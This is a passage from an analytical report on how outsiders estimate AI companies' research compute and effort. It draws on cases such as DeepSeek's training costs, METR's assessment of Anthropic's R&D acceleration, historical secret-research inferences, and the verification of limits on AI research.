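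Those methods can be partly tested. If Anthropic's fleet grew smoothly from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, it averaged about 560,000. Renting that many chips for a year at $1.30 to $1.95 per H100e-hour would cost $6.4 billion to $9.6 billion. The filed $7.33 billion falls within this range and implies a price of about $1.48. However, Epoch AI derived the starting chip count from leaked spending and the final one partly from OpenAI's memo to investors. The chip and price estimates could also both be wrong, with errors that cancel out.

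The companies with filings are also the easiest to estimate. Investors were about to buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, so many people had access to the companies' figures and reasons to pass them on. Outsiders' estimates for a private company that is not raising money are probably worse, and there will be no published accounts to check them against.

Anthropic's prospectus did not state how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each of their cloud marketplaces, although more than 40% of its revenue comes through them (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). As of early November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing from them either. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate what Anthropic pays per chip at each supplier. The accounts also measure computing in dollars, so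 they do not confirm how many chips the company runs. The best figure for its research share in 2026, about 70%, is still an outside estimate.

Some of these gaps may narrow when Anthropic publishes its first annual report as a listed company. The report will include the auditor's account of the items that were hardest to check, which a prospectus does not have to contain. But being listed does not guarantee that a company will disclose its research effort. Google and Meta have published audited accounts for years, and Epoch AI's estimates for their AI divisions are still the least certain of the five.

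## Past inferences about secret research that proved right or wrong

The 2026 filings made it possible to check outsiders' figures for revenue and costs. Inferences about secret research are harder to check because those who know the answer may keep it secret for decades. Enough is now public to judge outsiders' conclusions in the five cases below, although part of the DeepSeek case is still disputed.

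### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American ones. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. The company said this figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes.

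In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people concluded that a small company could now match American laboratories for about $6 million, and that the industry had bought too many chips. Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot.

The $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run had been public since December, along with a warning about what it left out. People mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of a research programme. Final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute at the three companies for which Epoch AI had both numbers. If DeepSeek resembled them, V3's final run implies research compute of $25 million to $58 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates of V3's cost that range from tens of millions to several hundred million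 dollars.

DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for the run itself has held up. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated 2.5 million from the size of the model and its training data. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis by Will DePue from November 2026, calculated that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. Anyone can check the model's size, because DeepSeek published the model, but the amount of training data, 14.8 trillion tokens, is the company's own figure. A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens for each of the model's 671 billion parameters, gives 13.4 trillion.

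On January 31, 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues published very different numbers in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. By their estimate, about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were mostly H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

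The $1.6 billion is the purchase price of every server, including those High-Flyer used for trading, while the $5.6 million is two months' rent on 2,048 chips. Spread over five years, $1.6 billion is $320 million a year, and V3's final run comes to less than 2% of that, far below the share at the other three companies. Either the fleet was smaller than SemiAnalysis thought, or much of it was used for other work, or DeepSeek used an unusually large share of its computing for experiments. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind its chip estimates, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

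Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek had left the figure for computing power out of the R1 paper because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. DeepSeek published the figure in September 2025, and it was small. R1 had cost $294,000 to train, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News, carrying a Reuters story, reported that the training took 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to only $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably includes other steps.

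If DeepSeek's figure is complete, the company's silence was not hiding anything large. But the figure may be incomplete, because the company's figure for V3 left out all the experiments. DeepSeek did acknowledge for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare for R1. This fits the claim by Patel and colleagues that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted exports, but doesn't confirm the number.

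It is still disputed whether DeepSeek also had H100s obtained after the US banned their export. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had "large volumes" of them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

The November 2026 analysis by Unemployment Labs added evidence from the models themselves. Training starts from random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished model, so an analyst can search for the type of chip that reproduces them. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It matched DeepSeek's V3 to the Hopper generation, as the company had said, and two V4 models from April 2026 to the newer Blackwell generation. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

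This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, which US officials and journalists had already alleged. It doesn't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. It directly identifies only the chips that generated the starting numbers, though the same chips probably did the training. It also can't settle the argument about H100s, because H100s and H800s leave the same traces.

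| Question | Well supported | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | About 2.8 million chip-hours | The true price per chip-hour |
| The whole cost of developing V3 | More than $5.6 million | How much more |
| Chips behind V3 | Nvidia's Hopper generation | Whether they included H100s |
| Chips behind V4 | Access to Blackwell chips | Where the chips were and how DeepSeek got access |
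| DeepSeek's total fleet | At least 2,048 H800s and some A100s | SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips and $1.6 billion |

The last row matters most for estimating research effort, and outsiders have made the least progress on it. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, or roughly 5,000 to 6,300 H100e. Like the $5.6 million figure, this estimate covers only one final training run.

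### Broadcom's unnamed customer

In September 2025 Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, told investors that a new customer, which he did not name, had placed a firm order, according to The Star's *Broadcom sees strong AI growth for fiscal 2026 on new customer addition* (2025). The order was worth more than $10 billion, and many observers took the buyer to be OpenAI, according to Parameter, a financial news site.

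When Broadcom reported its next quarterly results, Tan revealed that the customer was Anthropic. He added that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

The guess that OpenAI had placed the order was reasonable. Earlier in 2025 Tan had said that four potential customers were working closely with Broadcom to create their own chips, so people looked for an AI company with a chip project, and OpenAI had one. They overlooked that a company could also become a Broadcom customer by ordering Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to make. Anthropic used TPUs, so it could place a huge order with Broadcom without a chip project of its own.

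At $45,000 per H100e, the cost of Google's Nebraska data centre, $10 billion buys about 220,000 H100e. An analyst who mistakenly credited the order to OpenAI would have added that amount to OpenAI's future total and left it out of Anthropic's. The analyst might also have concluded that OpenAI's own chip was nearly ready. Giving OpenAI perhaps a 60% chance of being the buyer, and spreading the rest over other large AI developers, would have made both errors smaller.

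### Apple's rented chips

Observers often described Apple as a laggard in AI, partly because its capex was far lower than that of Microsoft, Google or Meta. In 2024 Apple disclosed in a paper that it had trained its own language models on Google's TPUs. Apple rented the chips, so they did not appear in its capex.

The paper showed that Apple could train models without buying chips, which weakened the evidence that it was behind in AI. But it didn't show how much research Apple was doing, and a company can rent computing power and still be behind. Apple's total R&D expense would have been a better signal, since it includes rented computing. But that total also covers phones, laptops and chip design, so even a large increase in AI research could go unnoticed.

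### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, searched scientific journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own project.

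He was right. Britain and the United States were building a bomb, and their physicists had been holding back papers to keep the work from Germany. Germany was also studying fission for military use, although it never came close to a weapon. A lack of published papers could therefore accompany either a vast industrial project or a modest programme.

Flyorov's inference was strong because he knew the field had been publishing heavily before it went quiet. A general wartime halt in scientific publishing could not explain the silence, because new foreign journals were still reaching him. Scientific Russia's article for the anniversary of his birth, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, recounts that only the articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them.

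Flyorov's letter was less decisive than the popular story implies. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*, Soviet spies had reported the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The government therefore already had better evidence than missing papers when Flyorov wrote. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 and early 1943 to both intelligence reports and pressure from his scientists. Even then, Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, had to plead for more support.

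### Armen Alchian and the price of lithium

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. He and his colleagues wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used, but RAND's engineers would not tell them. Alchian used a government yearbook to find the companies that made the candidate metals, which included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and then followed their share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America rose while the others did not, so he wrote a memo naming lithium. RAND made him withdraw it.

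On March 1, 1954 the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll that used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The explosion was the largest in the country's history. Alchian had named the right metal, but his memo is lost. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from newspaper share prices and found a large rise:

| Date | Lithium Corporation share price |
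|---|---|
| January 2, 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 (the year's low) | $3.50 |
| December 31, 1953 | $5.13 |
| February 26, 1954 (last trading day before the test) | $8.88 |
| March 23, 1954 | $13.13 |
| December 30, 1954 | $28.75 |

In 1954 the shares rose 461%, compared with 61–64% for the makers of the other three metals. But the timing does not fit Alchian's recollection. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing his memo in January. The shares actually fell slightly over 1953 and did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Either he wrote the memo later than he remembered, or he relied on a much weaker price pattern.

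Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the weaker pattern. He used the first seven months of 1953 to estimate how the shares normally moved, then checked whether their later gains were larger than chance would likely produce. Lithium Corporation's gains were significant at the 5% level from mid-November to mid-December, with a brief dip. When he ended the baseline a month earlier, they were significant only at the 10% level. When he added data from after March 1954 to the baseline, the gains were generally not significant until the end of March. He notes that this version may hide a real effect, because the later prices could reflect demand for bomb material.

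Lithium Corporation's shares also had an ordinary reason to rise. On November 30, 1953, the company reported that its profit for the first nine months of the year had grown almost sevenfold, to $113,071. Makers of grease and ceramics were buying more lithium. Struby suggests that some investors may have known about the profits before the announcement, in which case the rise in late 1953 had little to do with the bomb.

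Alchian could have suspected lithium from press reports alone. As Newhard recounts, *Popular Science* had called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, while stressing that its use as fuel was speculation. On January 28, 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb". Investors read newspapers too, so the share prices may have reflected what the press had already printed, though this does not make his answer a lucky guess.

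The method suited this question unusually well because physics limited the possible fuels to a few, and one of them had a small, specialised producer with publicly traded shares. Lithium Corporation had sales of only $2.3 million in 1953, so government orders could transform its business. By 1956 its sales were more than five times as high. Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were so large and varied that a bomb contract would hardly have moved their shares.

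### The inferences that nobody retells

Flyorov and Alchian are famous because they were right. If 40 people had each guessed the bomb's metal at random from four candidates, about ten would have been right, and the other 30 would have had no reason to tell anyone about their guesses. We therefore can't learn much from two famous successes about how often such inferences work, unless we know how many people tried.

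Accounts of successful inferences also pick up exaggerations and errors as people retell them. The prices Alchian remembered made the rise before the test look much larger than it was. The Linda Hall Library lists *Physical Review Letters* among the journals Flyorov searched, but that journal first appeared in 1958.

US attempts to follow the Soviet bomb projects were less successful. Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb varied widely in the late 1940s. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came much earlier than the United States had expected. American scientists detected it with a system they had just finished setting up to pick up distant tests, and Holloway writes that the test might otherwise have remained secret. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme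 until its first test in August 1953.

Experts who had access to the same secrets could still disagree. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, confessed in January 1950 that he had spied for the Soviet Union. In 1952 Hans Bethe, another of the bomb's designers, argued that Fuchs's information would have led Soviet scientists to the same unworkable hydrogen bomb design that the Americans had first pursued. Edward Teller replied that the Soviet Union might well be far ahead. Russian archives later supported Bethe, showing that Soviet scientists had pursued that design until early 1954. Teller had correctly feared that Fuchs had passed on one idea that later proved essential, but Soviet scientists did not see its importance at the time.

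The modern cases are not a fair sample either. We know who placed Broadcom's order only because Tan chose to say, and we know Apple used Google's chips because Apple published a paper. Wrong guesses about companies that disclose nothing never come to light. A fairer test would record inferences in advance, each with a probability, and later score all of them.

### What separates the right inferences from the wrong

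The successful inferences answered questions with few possible answers. Flyorov asked whether a secret project existed, and Alchian asked which of four metals a bomb contained. The number of chips DeepSeek owns has far more possible values, and job advertisements cannot narrow it to one figure. Estimates of quantity can still be useful, but they need an interval, and SemiAnalysis published its estimate of 50,000 chips without one.

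A short list of candidates helps only if it includes the right answer. Alchian could take his candidates from physics, which allows few fuels for a hydrogen bomb, but nothing similar limited who could buy from Broadcom. Likelihood ratios would have shown how weak the evidence was about both Broadcom's customer and Apple. An unnamed $10 billion order was about as likely to come from Anthropic as from OpenAI. Apple's low capex was likely whether or not it did much AI research, because it could rent computing power.

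Independent evidence of a different kind is the best protection against a plausible mistake. Spies confirmed what Flyorov had inferred from journals. Calculations from V3's size supported DeepSeek's chip-hour figure, and traces in the published models supported the allegations about Blackwell chips. Nobody has published a comparable check on the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet.

The reliability of evidence also depends on whether those who control it have reason to mislead. The companies in Alchian's study had no reason to manipulate their share prices to mislead him. DeepSeek had reason to play down any chips it should not have had, and Nvidia had reason to defend its compliance with export rules, so their statements deserve less weight than traces that neither planned to leave. These methods also become less reliable once their targets know about them. A company that knows Flyorov's story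 can keep publishing minor papers on a topic after making the important work secret.

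## What estimation errors do to forecasts

Forecasters use estimates of research effort to extend trends, as inputs to models of how research produces better AI, and to judge which company leads. The harm from an error depends on the use and on whether the analyst misjudged the level of effort or its growth rate.

### Level errors and growth errors

Suppose a company's research compute grows by the same factor every year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will pass 10 million H100e. If the estimate of today's level is wrong, the forecast date moves by

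shift in years = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The invented laboratory's 90% interval allowed for an error of up to a factor of 1.8 in either direction. An error that large moves the forecast date for reaching the threshold by 0.53 years, or about six months, at threefold annual growth, and by about five months at fourfold. The shift is the same whether the threshold is one year away or six.

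An error in the growth rate is worse because it compounds. The table shows the effect of assuming fourfold growth when the true rate is threefold.

| Threshold, as a multiple of today's level | Forecast wait at fourfold growth | True wait at threefold growth | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 5 months |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 16 months |

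Growth rates are also easy to get wrong, because analysts calculate them from two uncertain levels. If each level could be off by a factor of 1.8 and the errors are independent, two estimates made a year apart leave the growth rate uncertain by a factor of 2.3. Measured fourfold growth could then be anything from 1.7-fold to 9-fold. With three years between the estimates, the range for annual growth narrows to about 3-fold to 5.3-fold.

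The growth rate may also change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled each year. If the two largest developers had 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Slower growth also means that an error in the estimated level moves forecast dates further. If compute doubles each year, an error of a factor of 1.8 moves a date by ten months.

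Growth in the combined figures for several companies can seem to accelerate even when no company's own growth has. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

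### Compute and labour in a forecasting model

A model published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, shows where research effort enters a forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calculates how much research a company produces from its computing power and its staff:

research production = C^ζ × (L ÷ (1 − f))^α

C is computing power, L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can do twice as much work. The exponents ζ and α set how quickly the returns to each input diminish. Research production improves the company's software, and better AI automates more tasks, which raises research production again.

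The forecasting model uses the estimate of a company's chips as C and the estimate of its staff as L. If ζ is 0.5 and the chip estimate is 1.8 times the true value, estimated research production is 1.34 times the true value, the square root of 1.8. A constant error in C may do no harm, because it cancels when the forecaster scales the model to match today's rate of progress. But an error in the growth of C does not cancel. If compute grows threefold a year when the forecaster assumed fourfold, research production falls 13% short of the forecast after one year and 44% short after four.

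METR varied the model's parameters to see which moved the forecast most. The two that delayed 99% automation far more than the rest were how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better and how slowly automation spreads. Estimates of research effort affect the first indirectly, because researchers usually estimate it by comparing past growth in research inputs with past improvements in software. If inputs grew faster than they thought, each improvement took more effort than they thought, and future ones will too.

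Assumptions about how much AI speeds up research can move a forecast by years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, came from forecasters who released a new model that December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

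### Ranking companies by effort

Estimates with wide intervals are enough to rank companies only when the estimates are far apart. OpenAI planned to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion. If each figure could be off by 1.8 times, independently, there is still a 94% chance that OpenAI spent more. If one company's estimate were only 1.3 times the other's, with the same possible errors, the chance that the company with the higher estimate spent more would be about 70%.

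Even a correct ranking of companies by effort can mislead a forecaster about whose models are best. After METR's November 2026 report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and taken the lead on a public index of AI capability. A forecaster who ranked the two by their 2025 research compute would have picked OpenAI. One possible reason is that the companies get different amounts of help from their own AI. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's assessment, ranks Anthropic first for how much AI speeds up its engineering, followed by OpenAI and then, well behind, Google DeepMind.

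### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that relied on data no outsider had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

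The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

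*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

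Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. That check would have provided rare inside evidence of how a company allocates its chips.

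The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew internally. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in its public August risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning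 threshold.

This was METR's second criticism of the company's reasoning that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions.

### What public signals suggested

An outsider tracking Anthropic's inputs would probably have missed most of the acceleration. The company's compute spending was growing somewhat faster in 2026 than in 2025, but METR ruled out training compute as the cause. Anthropic was also hiring quickly, as it had been for years. The input that changed most was the amount of work done by AI agents. OpenAI publishes figures for its own agents, but outsiders know little about how much work Anthropic's agents do.

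One published figure did suggest a large change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

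Doubling each researcher's output does not double the pace of AI progress, which comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time, and if the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of the labour speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI, Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed to double overall progress at between four and nine times. Cotra also works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

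That estimate applies to the start of the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra guesses that it takes about ten times as much today, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

An outsider could have worked through the same steps in reverse in July. Kwa's minimum of two implies that algorithms improve 1.41 times as fast as before. Cotra's figures imply that algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of progress, so overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is much closer to no acceleration than to METR's figure. It is also close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

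Counting only human researchers causes a much larger error than misjudging the number of chips. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, an analyst who uses only their headcount understates labour tenfold. Under the same square-root rule, the estimate of research production is then too low by a factor of 3.2, while a chip count that is off by a factor of 1.8 changes the estimate by a factor of 1.34. The labour error also grows as AI agents improve, so it affects the forecast like an error in the growth rate.

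Forecasters who had relied on public evidence changed their minds after METR's report. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly earlier forecast dates, although it added evidence on coding speed-ups and revenue.

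By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put progress five months ahead of their scenario. The chance of that was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers without AI. Now all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. One inside measurement had moved their forecasts by a year or more, about twice as much as a 1.8-fold error in the level of compute would.

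The group's new dates are also uncertain, and it published them quickly with a warning about possible modelling errors. Its model gave a median of February 2027 using only the 1.7 figure, and a later one when it also assumed a 1.2-times speed-up in May.

### Can benchmarks replace estimates of effort?

Instead of estimating research effort, forecasters could measure progress directly by testing the models that companies release. Benchmarks showed faster progress before METR's report. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which predicted later results best. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed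 out that Anthropic's speed-up was also visible in the public ECI, without any internal scores.

Public tests lag behind the models a company's researchers are already using. At AECI's recent pace of about 29 points a year, a three-month delay in releasing a model hides about seven points of progress, which would have taken almost six months at the old pace. The delay may sometimes be much shorter. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two internal scores on METR's chart with the scores of public models from the same dates. The gaps were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. But these pairs are probably earlier and later versions of the same models, so they don't show how far a company's best unreleased model is ahead of its public ones.

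Small gaps matter most when an analyst is trying to spot a change of pace early. If the rate of progress doubled, scores six weeks later would be only about 1.7 points above the old trend, no more than the difference between two versions of one model.

With so few points, one unusual model can also hide a change of pace or create the appearance of one. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, a larger class of Anthropic model released in April 2026, with the same rate before and after. The internal models rule that out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's data well.

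Tests also stop measuring progress as models improve, because a model that already answers nearly every question has little room to score higher. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that even public models' research abilities were becoming harder to measure. Observed capability is still better evidence of how good a model is now than research effort is, since effort can rise without producing much.

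Benchmarks are least useful for explaining why progress sped up, and forecasts depend on the reason. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If Anthropic gained from the same training method a year later, with little help from coding agents, its scores should keep rising at a faster but steady rate. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

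The scores so far are consistent with either explanation. METR believes that other factors contributed in late 2025, which fits part of nostalgebraist's argument. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

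## Public signals as evidence in verifying limits on AI research

A forecaster who misjudges a company's research compute by a factor of 1.8 gets a date wrong by about six months. If a government enforcing a limit on AI research made the same error, it could punish a company that had complied or clear one that had not. Verification, or checking that everyone follows the agreed rules, therefore requires more than a good estimate.

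### What verification requires

Suppose a treaty limits each company's research compute to 250,000 H100e, and analysts can estimate it to within a factor of 1.7, as they could for the invented laboratory. If they estimate that a company uses 300,000 H100e, the chance that it is over the limit is only about 71% based on that estimate alone. To be 95% sure, they would need an estimate of at least 425,000. If a company really used 375,000, 50% over the limit, they would get an estimate that high only about a third of the time. Lowering the 425,000 threshold would catch more breaches but also lead to more false accusations.

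Inspectors also have to detect a breach in time to act on it. Patents and official surveys come far too late for that. Company accounts appear one to three months after the period they cover, so a 90-day training run could end before outsiders see the accounts for the quarter in which it began.

Evidence of a breach has to show who is responsible. Satellite images rarely reveal who uses the chips in a building, and a cloud provider may not know what its customer is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests addressing this problem by requiring cloud providers and governments to report breaches on their own computers or territory. A provider that should have noticed a breach and failed to report it would itself come under suspicion.

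Finally, other governments have to accept the evidence. The most accurate outside figures for Anthropic's finances were leaks, but nobody can question an unnamed source. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity, but the two companies are rivals. Satellite images and public filings are better evidence because anyone can examine them, as long as analysts also publish their full methods.

### Three tasks for public signals

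Inspectors would have to check the facilities that companies declare, find any that nobody declared, and establish what the known chips are doing.

| Task | Most useful public signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared facilities | Satellite images, permits, power connections | Only large discrepancies stand out |
| Finding undeclared facilities | Chip sales, suppliers' statements, satellite images, local notices | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
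| Checking what known chips do | Released models, papers, revenue, research hiring | The same chips can serve research and customers |

According to Baker and colleagues, a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the breach that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a company that wants to cheat will hide a data centre and have a 30% chance of getting caught.

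Public evidence works best on declared facilities, because inspectors know where to look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, with a central estimate of 81,000. If Huawei had declared 20,000 H100e there, the images would have cast serious doubt on the claim. A declaration of 50,000 would have been consistent with the images, although it is well below the central estimate.

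Analysts can look for undeclared facilities by tracing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, because only a few companies can make the chips, their memory and the machines that print them. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100 equivalents) to an owner, but located only 15% of the total in particular facilities. It had looked only for large facilities, however. A 5% error in the world total would be about 1 million H100 equivalents, almost as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

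Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100e, but think satellites may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of the regime to fail. Inspectors could still monitor known chips.

Without access, however, outsiders can learn least about how a company uses its known chips. Their estimates of the share used for research already span a wide range, and limits on particular kinds of research would be even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents of compute. Scher knows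 of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Limits on AI research are easier to verify because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. It also helps that few people can advance the leading models, plausibly tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. Papers, career moves and job postings would help inspectors decide whom to interview. Tracking people this way becomes less useful as AI agents do more of the research.

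### Why most alarms are false

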